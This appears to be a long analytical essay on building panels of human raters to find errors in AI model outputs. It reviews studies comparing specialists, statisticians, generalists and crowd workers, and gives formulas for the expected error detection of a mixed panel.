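Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked scientists to judge a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. They and a model developer then gave each fault a short label, and the team later grouped these labels into 20 error patterns. The scientists and the developer shared 20 of the 49 original labels. Another 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer.

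One question was about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer described a later test and left out the main early one. The developer labelled it "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The scientist, who knew the order of the tests, also saw that the chronology was wrong. Elsewhere, the developer was more likely to name faults in how the system had handled its material, such as overlooking or inventing a table, while the scientists were more likely to say that an omission would mislead a reader.

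The counts exaggerate the difference between the two sides. The developer's "referenced wrong equation or math symbols" and the scientists' "incorrect notation" could easily describe the same fault. The developer also worked from the scientists' comments, so they didn't have to find the errors alone. The labels are better evidence of what each side thought important than of what each could detect.

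In a second stage, ten other scientists read answers about their own papers and described the errors aloud. All ten found misinterpretations of a paper, and eight noticed that a main point was missing. One had asked what a diffractive optic is. The answer said that it changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion", which sounds learned but leaves out diffraction, the principle the device is named after. Another had asked how a safety system that works only in a crash helps during normal operation. The answer did not reflect that a crash and normal operation exclude each other.

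Some of the errors could be caught without this kind of knowledge. When the optics specialist asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties and uses instead, which a generalist could have noticed by rereading the question. No generalists rated these answers, so the study can't show how much of what the specialists found would have been missed by others. The team also used a fairly small model that it ran on its own computers, and the leading models of 2026 probably make fewer of the cruder mistakes.

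### Replies that experts call dismissive

Specialists can also differ from crowd workers on questions that aren't factual. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other tried to help. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the findings apply to AI outputs only by analogy. Three communication experts rated the conversations on 21 questions that crowd workers had already answered on the same scales, such as how far a reply validated the other person's feelings.

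Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Agreement between crowd workers and experts was low (median weighted kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.58 among the experts). The experts agreed most about visible behaviour, such as asking questions or giving advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding.

Experts and crowd workers differed most over replies that the experts called dismissive. In 48% of the conversations with such replies, at least one crowd worker thought the person replying had validated the other's feelings or shown understanding. One such reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this brushed the problem aside by treating it as something everyone goes through. Of the four crowd workers whose readings the paper describes, one agreed that it was dismissive, and the others saw validation, encouragement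 to say more, and understanding.

The 48% figure is a little unfair to the crowd, because a conversation could have up to 11 crowd workers, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who gives an odd answer. But no two of the three experts ever contradicted each other in this way.

Everyone answered the same questions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference. Effort might, since all three experts were authors of the paper and had good reason to take care. Lack of training is probably not the whole explanation, because the crowd workers for one set of conversations had up to an hour of training and were still less consistent than the experts.

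It is less clear that the crowd workers were wrong. In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, the crowd workers agreed with them more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that support seekers and crowd workers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Still, if the aim is to predict whether someone will feel heard, the experts' ratings cannot simply be treated as the truth. The experts have a clearer advantage if the aim is to apply a professional standard consistently.

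### What specialists overlook

The scientists readily saw when a model had misunderstood their work, but they were much worse at noticing invented references. These were common in the answers, with false authors, journals and page numbers. Only one of the ten scientists in the second stage of the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues reported any before seeing the list of error patterns. Some were found by accident, as when one scientist spotted an error in their own name.

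The scientists then went through the answers again with 34 questions based on the list. This time, most of them found false references. The number who did was eight according to the paper's table and five according to its text, but either is a large improvement on one. The list may not explain all of the improvement, because the scientists were also reading the answers for a second time. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed another group to reread the answers without the list.

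Anyone with access to a library catalogue can check a reference, even without knowing optics or acoustics. The researchers suggest that the scientists did not know how often models invent references, and that looking them up was tedious in a session with limited time. Someone who knew how models tend to fail would probably have checked the references first. A panel may need that knowledge as well as knowledge of the subject.

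The five physicians may also have missed invented facts. Besides scoring each answer, they could flag such facts, and they did so once in 450 ratings. Because nobody had planted false facts or checked every claim, the low count could mean either that the models invented very little or that the physicians did not look closely.

Specialists in the same subject also differ in how strictly they score errors. Among the six translators who marked errors in the Chinese–English texts for Freitag and colleagues, the strictest gave an average error score of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50. The differences were larger for fluency, where one translator's score was more than three times another's. They did not all rate the same documents, but each rated the same number of segments from every system, so much of the gap probably comes from the translators themselves. The same system could look much better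 or worse depending on who rated it, so developers comparing two systems should have the same translators rate both on the same documents.

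## What does a methodologist add to a panel of domain specialists?

Most of the scientists who judged answers about their own papers overlooked the invented references, so a panel of specialists can all miss the same kind of error. They could also miss errors of method, because organisers tend to choose raters for their knowledge of the subject. In a survey of clinical journals in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), editors rated subject expertise as more important than expertise in research methods when they chose reviewers, even though 97% of them gave methodological criteria great weight when deciding which papers to accept. Bennett, Leary and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal*, cite a recent survey in which 36 of 107 editors of biomedical journals still rarely or never used a specialised statistical review.

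### A trial that randomised the panel

The best evidence on what a methodologist adds comes from *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), which randomised the composition of the panel. The study took place at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. Between May 2004 and March 2005 the journal received 327 research papers, and its editors thought 131 were worth sending to reviewers.

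For each paper, the editors first chose two clinicians who knew the subject. The team then randomly assigned 129 papers to one of four groups: the two clinicians alone, the clinicians plus a statistical reviewer, the clinicians plus a suggestion that they use a reporting checklist, or the clinicians plus both. The order matters because editors who knew that a statistician would read a paper might have chosen different clinicians. Of the 39 statistical reviewers, 16 had degrees in statistics and 13 had degrees in medicine, so a third of them were arguably domain specialists as well as methodologists.

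Two evaluators scored each paper when it arrived and again after the authors revised it, without knowing which group it was in. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180. The 115 papers in the main analysis averaged 84.5 before revision.

Papers in the two groups without a statistical reviewer improved by 4.5 and 4.7 points, and those in the two groups with one improved by 9.1 and 11.3. Cobo's team estimated that the statistical reviewer added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7) and the checklist added 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1). Adding a statistician therefore roughly doubled the benefit of review. But the benefit without one was small, and 5.5 points is less than 4% of the scale's range.

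The published intervals look too narrow. The paper gives the standard deviation of the improvements as 6.4 points, and 55 papers had a statistical reviewer while 60 did not. The usual formula then gives

$$5.5 \pm 1.96 \times 6.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{55} + \tfrac{1}{60}}$$

or about 3.2 to 7.8, roughly twice the published width. The effect is still well above zero, but its size is less certain than the paper suggests. The same calculation for the checklist gives about −1.4 to 3.2.

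The checklist result is also weak evidence against checklists. The journal enclosed one with its letter to the reviewers and suggested some others, but never asked whether anyone had used them. Two of the 36 items improved significantly and two got significantly worse, which could easily be chance.

### Which parts of the papers improved

The statistical reviewer made a significant difference to ten of the 36 items. The table shows the four largest gains and four items that did not improve significantly.

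| Item | Average score at submission (1–5) | Extra improvement with a statistical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative methods | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| Clear reporting | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Study design | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Reporting of multiple measures | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| Confidence intervals | 1.9 | not significant |
| Limitations of the study | 1.8 | not significant |
| Generalising from the results | 2.1 | not significant |
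| Strength and tone of conclusions | 2.2 | not significant |

The other six gains were in sample-size calculations, diagnostic tests, figures and tables, organisation, style, and an item on oversights and possible fakery.

The bottom half of the table is surprising, because a statistician ought to notice a missing confidence interval or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, and the low starting scores left plenty of room for improvement. Perhaps the statisticians did complain and the authors refused to tone down their claims. We can't tell from the trial, because the team did not analyse the reviewers' comments or check which suggestions the authors followed. With only 115 papers, the trial could also have missed modest gains.

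The gain for study design must have come from authors describing their designs better, since they could not redesign a study they had already finished. The scale rates how well a paper reports the research, so a badly designed study can score well if its authors are open about what they did.

For the same reason, the 5.5 points are not a count of errors caught. The score goes up if a statistician asks for a clearer table, but it may hardly move if the statistician finds a flaw that no revision can repair.

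The trial also cannot separate the effect of the statistician's expertise from the effect of an extra reader. Papers with a statistical reviewer had three reviewers and the others had two, as Cobo and colleagues acknowledge. A third clinician might have brought some of the same improvement, especially in organisation and style, which can be judged without statistical training. A comparison group of papers reviewed by three clinicians would have separated the two effects.

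Both evaluators also helped write the study, and Cobo is a statistician who may have valued the changes that other statisticians asked for, which blinding would not prevent. The blinding itself worked fairly well. When the evaluators guessed whether a statistician had reviewed a paper, they were right 61% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance, and adjusting for their guesses changed the effect little.

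### More trials at the same journal

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines this trial with an earlier one and finds that a statistical reviewer improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). If scores follow a bell curve, the average paper with a statistical reviewer was better than about 72% of the papers without one.

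The combined figure adds less evidence than it seems to. The same team ran both trials at the same journal. Of the 105 papers in the combined analysis, 62 came from the 2007 trial, after the analysts left out the groups that received the checklist. The other 43 remained from the 82 papers in the earlier trial, which had not found a significant effect on its main outcome.

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a third trial at *Medicina Clínica*, which combined the statistician with the checklist. Cobo wrote an additional review that listed what each paper lacked according to the relevant reporting guideline. Some requests were routine, such as those for the dates of data collection, and others concerned the analysis. In one, Cobo asked authors who had grouped patients by a numerical measurement to check whether a different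 cutoff gave the same result.

The team assigned 51 papers to receive this review and 41 to go without it, although four of the 41 received it anyway. Overall quality improved in 43% of the first group and 20% of the second. The average difference was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.54, so it could be due to chance. Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than the ordinary reviewers'. The team thinks that high methodological standards are hard to meet so late in a study, which seems right, because an author can still quickly add a confidence interval at that stage but not a control group.

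### What methodologists comment on

None of these trials shows which faults the statisticians caught and the clinicians missed. A more direct comparison comes from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which in 1997 began sending every original research paper to one of two methodologists as well as to its regular reviewers. In *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*, Day, Schriger and colleagues (2002) sorted the comments in 125 reviews by the methodologists and 68 by regular reviewers into 99 categories.

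Of the regular reviewers' comments, 45% had nothing to do with methods or statistics. The methodologists commented most often on the presentation of results (33% of one's comments and 28% of the other's). After that, one focused on study methods and the other on statistical methods. Most of the regular reviewers did not know that a methodologist would read the paper, so they had not left the methods to someone else.

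When both kinds of reviewer commented on methods, they often contradicted each other. Presumably one of them was wrong in some of these cases, but Day and colleagues classified the comments without reporting who was right. Their figures therefore show what each kind of reviewer pays attention to, but not which real errors each kind detects.

*The effect of dedicated methodology and statistical review on published manuscript quality* (Schriger, Cooper and colleagues, 2002) measured how much a journal's methodologists had missed during review. They drew up a form with 84 items, most of them describing substandard features, and two raters applied it to 32 papers the journal had published. About 12% of the ratings identified a substandard feature. The methodologists had commented on only 44% of these during review, although they had chosen the items themselves.

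The methodologists' detection rate was probably higher than 44%, because that figure excludes faults they caught and the authors corrected before publication. The methodologists also commented on 10% of the items where the published paper was sound. If all of those comments had led authors to fix real faults, the methodologists would have caught about two thirds of the faults in the original papers. Some of the comments were probably false alarms, so the true rate should lie between 44% and two thirds.

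That is still higher than the 30% of major errors that reviewers found in Schroter's trial, though the faults here were different and had not been planted. But about half of the methodologists' comments led to no improvement, either because the authors rejected the advice or because they ignored it and the editors did not follow up.

### Why statistical training hardly predicts good reviews

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, found little sign that reviewers with statistical training write better reviews, which is some evidence against the usefulness of methodologists. They surveyed 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their backgrounds and compared the answers with editors' scores for 2,856 of their reviews. Of the reviewers, 31% had a degree in statistics or epidemiology, and 57% had formal training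 in critical appraisal, which means judging the strength of published evidence.

Neither qualification significantly predicted better reviews. A statistics degree came closest, with a weak trend towards fewer unacceptable reviews (p = 0.09), but it did not distinguish excellent reviews from satisfactory ones. Even with every background variable included, the statistical model's predictions were barely better than chance.

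In 1998, Nick Black and colleagues had reported the opposite for the *BMJ*, where reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, as did younger reviewers. In interim results that the team presented at the 1997 Peer Review Congress, based on 286 pairs of reviews, trained reviewers' reviews were better by a quarter of a standard deviation.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. According to Callaham and Tercier, the predictors in Black's study explained only 2% of the variation in review quality. An effect that small could easily not be significant in another study, and the trend at *Annals* was in the same direction. *Annals* had also stopped using reviewers who regularly scored badly, which left less variation for training to explain. The definitions also differed, since Callaham and Tercier counted only people with a degree.

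The tiny effect of training is harder to reconcile with the clear benefit at *Medicina Clínica*, but the results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Callaham, Tercier and Black tested whether a trained person writes a better review overall, whereas Cobo's trial tested whether a panel does better once a trained person joins it, so someone whose own reviews are unremarkable can still be the right person to add.

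In the invented detection matrix for the ibuprofen answer, the pharmacist finds more errors on average than the statistician, so an editor who scored them separately would prefer the pharmacist. But if the panel already has one pharmacist and raters catch errors independently, adding a second pharmacist raises the expected share of errors found from 68% to 84%, while adding the statistician raises it to 91%. Most of the difference comes from one error, the missing comparison group, which two pharmacists would report 64% of the time and the mixed pair 94%.

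The reviewers' instructions probably matter too. The statistical reviewers at *Medicina Clínica* knew what the journal wanted from them, but an emergency physician with a statistics degree, given an ordinary invitation, may spend the whole review on clinical questions. If *Annals* was still using dedicated methodologists when Callaham and Tercier collected their data, its editors may also have given other reviewers little credit for comments on method.

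### Statistical review and retractions

Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications*, looked for a benefit much further downstream. They asked journal editors how they organised peer review and linked the answers to 833,172 articles published since 2000, of which journals had retracted 670. These rates follow from their counts:

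| How the journal reviewed statistics | Retractions per 10,000 articles |
|---|---|
| Statistics plays no role in the field | 16.4 |
| No special attention to statistics | 4.2 |
| Part of every reviewer's job | 7.0 |
| Additional specialist reviewer | 5.3 |

Horbach and Halffman found that journals with specialist statistical reviewers had fewer retractions than the overall average of 8.0, but journals that gave statistics no special attention had even fewer. They also found no substantial effect on retractions for errors or problems with data, although they later imply that there was one. They conclude that their results are no evidence that specialist statistical review works.

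This is only weak evidence that it fails. Journals rarely retract a paper because it lacks a comparison group or overstates its conclusions, and most retractions involve misconduct. A journal that takes statistics seriously might also be more willing to retract a bad paper, which would hide any benefit. Journals whose editors thought statistics irrelevant had the highest retraction rate, so differences between fields probably affect the whole table. Only about 6% of the editors replied, and their journals had more retractions than usual.

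### What a methodologist could check in a model's output

Bennett and colleagues summarise a workshop in which experienced statistical reviewers explained how they work. The reviewers start from the research question, because descriptive, predictive and causal studies need different methods. They then look for results that do not match the stated methods, unplanned analyses, missing results, and conclusions more favourable than the data support. Much of this would also apply to reviewing a model's output.

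A methodologist can help domain specialists catch errors in causal claims. For example, a company asks a model whether remote work reduces staff turnover. The model reports that remote employees resign less often and recommends letting everyone work from home. A methodologist would ask how the remote employees came to be remote. A personnel manager may know that senior staff had first choice and seldom leave anyway, so seniority could explain the difference. Catching the error may take both of them, because the methodologist knows to ask the question but needs the manager to answer it.

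The choice of statistical test is harder for a domain specialist to judge. Suppose a model compares two blood pressure drugs using ten patients, five on each drug, with 20 readings per patient. It treats the 200 readings as independent and reports a highly significant difference. But readings from the same person resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of readings per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the effective number of independent readings is

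$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 readings provide only about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the true standard error is more than three times what the model calculated. A cardiologist could confirm that every reading is plausible and still miss the error in the model's calculation.

Selective use of evidence may not be visible in a model's output. If a model runs 20 independent tests on data that contain no real effects, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is significant at the usual 5% level. An answer that mentions only that result looks like a single successful analysis. A methodologist would need a record of everything the model ran to catch the problem, and a panel that sees only final answers doesn't have one. A literature summary can mislead in the same way if it accurately describes three favourable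 trials but leaves out five that found no effect.

Very few studies seem to have statisticians or other methods experts grade AI-written analyses, and apparently none randomly adds a methodologist to a panel rating model outputs. The case for adding one rests on trials that are now at least 15 years old and were run at medical journals, mostly at a single journal. The benefit could be smaller for model outputs, because research papers nearly always draw a conclusion from data, but many of the outputs developers want rated, such as translations and recipes, do not, and a methodologist would have nothing special to contribute to rating those. The benefit could also be larger, because journal reviewers have usually done research and know something about method, while raters of model outputs may know much less and leave more for a methodologist to find.

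Methodologists' limited time is another reason to use them selectively. In the 2011 trial by Cobo and colleagues, a senior statistician needed about 28 minutes to read each paper and another 41 to write the review, and Bennett and colleagues report that statistical reviewers are in short supply. Developers could send methodologists only the outputs that analyse data, summarise studies or make causal claims.

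## When do generalists and outsiders do as well as specialists?

Domain specialists are scarce and expensive, so developers could save a lot by using generalists wherever generalists would find the same errors. In two experiments on software documents, people with less relevant degrees found more errors than people with more relevant ones.

### Software inspectors without a computing degree

Software companies have people inspect requirements documents, which describe what a system must do, for defects such as gaps and contradictions, because mistakes are cheaper to fix before anyone has written code. In *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008) report an inspection experiment with over 70 professionals at Microsoft. Those with degrees unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than the computer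 science graduates. Having a master's degree or doctorate made no significant difference, and neither did industry experience. The only experience that helped was in writing requirements.

*Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections* (Albayrak and Carver, 2014) repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. Inspectors with degrees related to software engineering were again less effective. This time experience also mattered, as did the inspector's company and command of English. The same result in two countries is unlikely to be due to chance, but Carver worked on both studies and the second reused the first one's materials with some changes, so a quirk of the materials could have affected both results.

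A common explanation is that specialists fill gaps from their own knowledge and so don't notice them. Suppose a document says the system locks an account after three failed logins. A programmer who has built many login pages will assume the failures must be consecutive and that the customer can reset the password. Someone who has never built one may ask how the customer gets back in.

In *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, Mehrotra and Berry quote a participant at a 1969 NATO conference who recommended having an "intelligent ignoramus" read the documentation to find the holes in it. They also surveyed 40 people, most of whom had managed software projects. The most common view was that reviewing requirements takes knowledge of the subject, but that ignorance of it also helps. They acknowledge that a survey of opinions cannot show whether this is true.

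*Incomplete Software Requirements and Assumptions Made by Software Engineers* (Albayrak, Kurtoğlu and Bıçakçı, 2009) reports that engineers fill gaps in requirements without saying so. In the experiment, 251 engineers from eight companies received incomplete requirements. The number of assumptions they stated openly depended on whether they responded with source code, pseudocode or a prototype. All the participants were engineers, so the experiment does not show that outsiders fill fewer gaps.

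Other results fit the explanation less well. If knowing about software makes people overlook gaps, more years in the industry should have made the Microsoft inspectors worse, but had no significant effect. Experience in writing requirements helped, though it may have taught inspectors which gaps cause trouble. The explanation also predicts that computing graduates will miss omissions but find contradictions as well as anyone else. A difference in the total number of defects found cannot test this, because the total combines both kinds.

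Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested a related idea by giving teams of three half an hour to think of features for a word processor that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. Some participants knew a language such as Persian or Hebrew and were familiar with the problem, while others had just been introduced to it in a short lecture. Across 40 teams, the mix of familiar and unfamiliar members had no significant effect on the number or quality of ideas, although Niknafs and Berry see some support for mixed teams. They conclude that it helps to include someone who is new to the subject but has a background in computing. Inventing features is a different task from finding defects, so this doesn't refute the gap-filling explanation, but it suggests that ignorance alone doesn't help much.

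The difference could also come from hiring. A company may hire a history graduate only if they read and write unusually well, while a computing graduate can get the job by programming well. The non-computing graduates would then find more defects because they read better, regardless of what they know about software. This seems at least as plausible as gap-filling, and the effect of English proficiency in Turkey suggests that careful reading is a large part of the task. Because degrees were not randomly assigned, the experiments can't show which explanation is right. In either case, a developer choosing raters would learn more from giving them a short test with planted errors than from looking at their degrees.

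### Experts who disagree about the same texts

A more recent comparison included real subject experts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, revisited 14 political science studies that had sorted texts into categories. The three, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled 100 texts from each study, as did 13 language models. Crowd workers labelled 20 texts per study: the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

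For two of the studies, five experts with doctorates and relevant experience labelled the same 20 texts as the crowd workers. One study used United Nations speeches on climate change, and the other used World Bank loan conditions. Everyone followed the same written instructions and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a loan condition concerned fiscal policy. The texts were not AI outputs, so the results apply to model answers only by analogy.

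The table shows how often two labels for the same text matched. "Easy" texts are those on which the models agreed most.

| Group | Match within the group, easy | Match within the group, hard | Match with experts, easy | Match with experts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93.3% | 60.0% | – | – |
| PhD students | 93.3% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Language models | 98.6% | 57.1% | 89.5% | 56.4% |
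| Crowd workers | 60.4% | 65.6% | 68.3% | 65.8% |

On easy texts, the students matched the experts almost as often as the experts matched one another. On hard texts, the experts' agreement fell to 60%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Agreement also fell for the students and models, while the crowd workers' agreement was already low on easy texts. The models' drop means little because the team chose the texts by how much the models disagreed, but that choice did not force the experts to disagree about the same texts. With five experts and 20 hard texts in all, the 60% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

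These figures make it risky to treat one expert's labels as the truth. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two experts disagree, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half their rate of disagreement:

$$\text{average error rate} \geq \frac{1 - P_o}{2}$$

$P_o$ is again the share of items on which two raters agree. The experts' average error rate is therefore at least 3% on the easy texts and 20% on the hard ones, and higher if they sometimes make the same mistake. A flawless model scored against a typical expert from this group would appear to get at least 20% of the hard texts wrong.

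Nakamura and colleagues interpret much of the disagreement as a sign that some hard texts may have no single right answer, and they suggest reporting a range in such cases. Suppose experts read 100 model answers and decide that 10 contain an error, 70 do not, and 20 could reasonably go either way. The error rate is then between 10% and 30%, and reporting a single figure would hide how much depends on the unclear cases.

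The instructions can also cause disagreement. One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether an adviser's statement during a Cold War crisis concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The three students' agreement on this task, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (related to kappa), was only 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, labelled the same texts again, and reached 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from practice, but most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first attempt, also agreed with the students more under the new instructions.

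Equal agreement does not mean equal accuracy, so these results don't show that expertise is useless. The experts also had little room to use what they knew, because the instructions defined the category and the text supplied the other information they needed. And a PhD student in political science is hardly an outsider to political texts. The study is a reasonable argument for replacing a specialist in climate politics with a careful political scientist on similar tasks, but not with whoever is available.

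### Attention and screening

The crowd workers did badly even on the easy texts, although the team had blocked copying and pasting and checked for bots. Inattention could explain this. If 40% of the workers had labelled every easy text correctly and the rest had guessed, two workers would have agreed 58% of the time, and a worker would have been right 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the observed ones, if we treat the experts' labels as correct. But the figures would be the same if every worker had tried hard and got 70% right, so agreement alone cannot show whether the workers were careless or confused.

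In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) studied a task that requires less background knowledge. Raters see a source passage and a second text, sometimes written by an AI system, and decide whether the second is consistent with the first. One passage stated that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check was "She is the nominee in 2016." The original dataset labelled this inconsistent, but anyone who compared the two texts could see that the label was wrong.

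Three crowd workers labelled each of 400 texts, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.07). The team had screened the workers only lightly, though it rejected many poor answers and had other workers redo them. Workers who had labelled more texts did better, perhaps because practice helped or because the careless ones left early.

The paper's "experts" were two of its authors, who knew the task well but had no particular training in the subjects of the texts, so they were really careful generalists. They labelled 222 texts on which the models had disagreed with the original label. These texts were probably harder than average, but the two still reached a kappa of 0.49, while the crowd workers' kappa on disputed texts was about zero. Subject knowledge can't explain a gap this wide, since neither group was chosen for it. Familiarity with the task and a reason to take care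 are better explanations.

The two authors then discussed the roughly 54 texts they disagreed on, which left about 15 disagreements and raised their kappa to 0.85. Unless one of them simply gave way, most of their disagreements came from slips or misunderstandings that a conversation could clear up, rather than from ambiguous texts. A developer who wants ground-truth labels should have raters discuss disputed items before deciding that an item has no right answer.

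Nahum and colleagues also found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels in the four datasets were wrong. Correcting them raised the language models' scores by up to 15%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not recheck texts where the models agreed with the original label.

Stricter screening does not necessarily make crowd workers accurate. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers had to pass a qualification task before marking errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from tables of data. The researchers checked a sample of 108 marks and judged 45.3% correct.

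This figure slightly understates how well the workers did, because it leaves out 17 marks that were in the wrong category and 4 that were partly right. If those marks still pointed at real problems, about 65% of the sample did. But 31 marks, or 29%, were plainly incorrect. The check also didn't measure how many errors the workers missed. Language models did about as well, with 49.5% of their marks correct, although their sample included a second and harder task.

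The workers spent an average of 129 seconds on each text. A typical text was about 118 words long, and workers had to compare every claim in it with the data. The low accuracy may partly reflect how little time they took. It does show that giving raters all the evidence is not enough if they don't go through it.

### Fluent text

Whether lay people can replace experts also depends on how well the text is written. In 2009, Ehud Reiter, who researches computer-generated text, took part in an evaluation of weather forecasts by both lay people and experts. He reports in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023) that the two groups' results did not differ much. Forecasts are a favourable case for lay raters because most people read them regularly and know what they need from them.

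Reiter now thinks that lay ratings are less useful for the fluent text that language models write. The main evidence is a counselling study led by Zixiu Wu and Simone Balloccu. Therapists and lay people rated "reflections", in which a therapist restates what a client has said, such as "It sounds like you're really upset with her". The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.74 for reflections written by the older model GPT-2, but only 0.44 for those written by its successor, GPT-3. Reiter suggests that the problems in GPT-3's reflections were subtler, or that the fluent writing misled the lay raters.

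Another possibility is that GPT-3's reflections varied less in quality. If nearly all of them were acceptable, the groups would have few large differences to agree about, and the correlation would fall even if the lay raters judged quality as well as before. One could test this by checking whether the therapists also agreed less with one another about GPT-3's reflections.

A second result does suggest that lay judgements are less stable than specialists'. Both experiments included the same reflections by real therapists. Raters judged them less coherent when they appeared alongside GPT-3's writing than alongside GPT-2's, and the drop was considerably larger among lay people. One lay rater called the same reflection coherent in the first experiment and incoherent in the second.

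GPT-3 dates from 2020. Current models write much better, so Reiter's concern probably applies more strongly to them, especially where a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. In Afolabi's study, for instance, lay readers trusted one model almost as much as another that physicians rated more accurate.

### Where a generalist is enough

Generalists have the best chance of matching specialists when the evidence they need is in front of them. A careful reader who isn't a lawyer can check whether a summary of a lease is faithful to the lease, but judging whether a clause is enforceable takes a lawyer. Developers can help generalists catch some errors by supplying the source. With a pharmacology reference beside the ibuprofen answer, a generalist could see that the sentence about COX-2 is false. The reference would help less with the missing warfarin warning, because the generalist would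 first have to think to look for an interaction.

Specific instructions should help too, as the Cold War task suggests, but they may not suit everyone. *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (Carver, 2003) reports early signs that inexperienced inspectors need detailed instructions, while too much detail makes experienced ones find fewer defects. A follow-up experiment, *Investigating the Interaction Between Inspection Process Specificity and Software Development Experience* (2003), gave people with different levels of experience either a detailed or a less detailed version of the same inspection technique and found very little difference between the groups. Clear definitions of what counts as an error are therefore a safer choice than step-by-step directions for finding one.

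Raters also need enough time to check each claim, and a reason to use it. Paying by the hour rather than by the item would remove one incentive to rush. But extra time does not ensure that raters catch errors, since even the more patient published researchers in Cole's study missed most of the discrepancies.

Ordinary readers are better than specialists at judging some faults. A pharmacist will understand an answer that warns against "concurrent NSAIDs", but someone asking about their mother may not realise that ibuprofen is one. An accurate warning doesn't help them if they don't understand it. Generalists are less reliable at predicting what will confuse other people, and in an experiment by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, novices found fewer interface problems than specialists did. It is better to ask lay readers what they would do after reading the answer, then have a pharmacist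 check whether that would be safe.

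## Does a mixed panel find more errors than a larger panel of one kind?

Suppose two pharmacists already rate a model's medical answers and the developer can add one more rater. A third pharmacist would probably catch some errors the first two missed through inattention. A statistician would catch fewer errors overall, but more of them might be ones the pharmacists had missed. The better choice depends on what the two pharmacists still miss, and the developer can calculate this from a detection matrix.

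### The chance that at least one rater finds an error

In the ibuprofen example, a pharmacist and a statistician together had a 94% chance of reporting the missing comparison group. This figure comes from multiplying the chances that each of them misses it, which gives $0.6 \times 0.1 = 6\%$ if their misses are independent. More generally, if $p_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $i$ reports error $j$, the probability that at least one member of the panel reports it is

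$$P_j = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})$$

The average of $P_j$ over all the errors is the share of errors that the panel can expect to find.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities of missing an error is correct only if their misses are independent, meaning that knowing one rater missed the error doesn't change the chance that another did. Errors can still differ in difficulty, because each has its own $p_{ij}$. But the misses may well not be independent if the raters talk while they work or learned from the same teacher.

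The same reasoning shows what a new rater $k$ would add to an existing panel. The expected number of new errors is

$$\sum_j p_{kj} \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})$$

where the product covers the raters already on the panel. A new rater is therefore most useful if they are good at finding the errors that the panel usually misses.

Both formulas count an error as found if any rater reports it, whereas a majority vote could discard an error that only one rater caught. False alarms also add up. If three raters each independently report 10% of sound statements as errors, 27% of sound statements will receive at least one false report, and someone will have to check them all.

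### Sixteen faults in a telephone bank

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) provides real figures for these formulas from an experiment on a telephone banking system. Evaluators read the transcript of a call in which a customer tries to move $1,000 between accounts. The customer has to key in a ten-digit account number and the amount in cents, and learns only at the end that they cannot use this function. The evaluators listed the features of the dialogue that would make the system hard to use.

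Three groups took part. The 31 novices were computer science students who had not studied interface design. The 19 regular specialists had worked or taken graduate degrees in usability, the study of how easy products are to use. The 14 double specialists knew usability and also had experience with telephone interfaces. On average, a single novice found 22% of the 16 known problems, a regular specialist 41% and a double specialist 60%. The table lists some of these problems, using Nielsen's numbering, and the share of each group that reported each one.

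| Problem | Novices | Regular specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Error message comes much too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| 5. "Primary account" instead of "checking account" | 10% | 47% | 43% |
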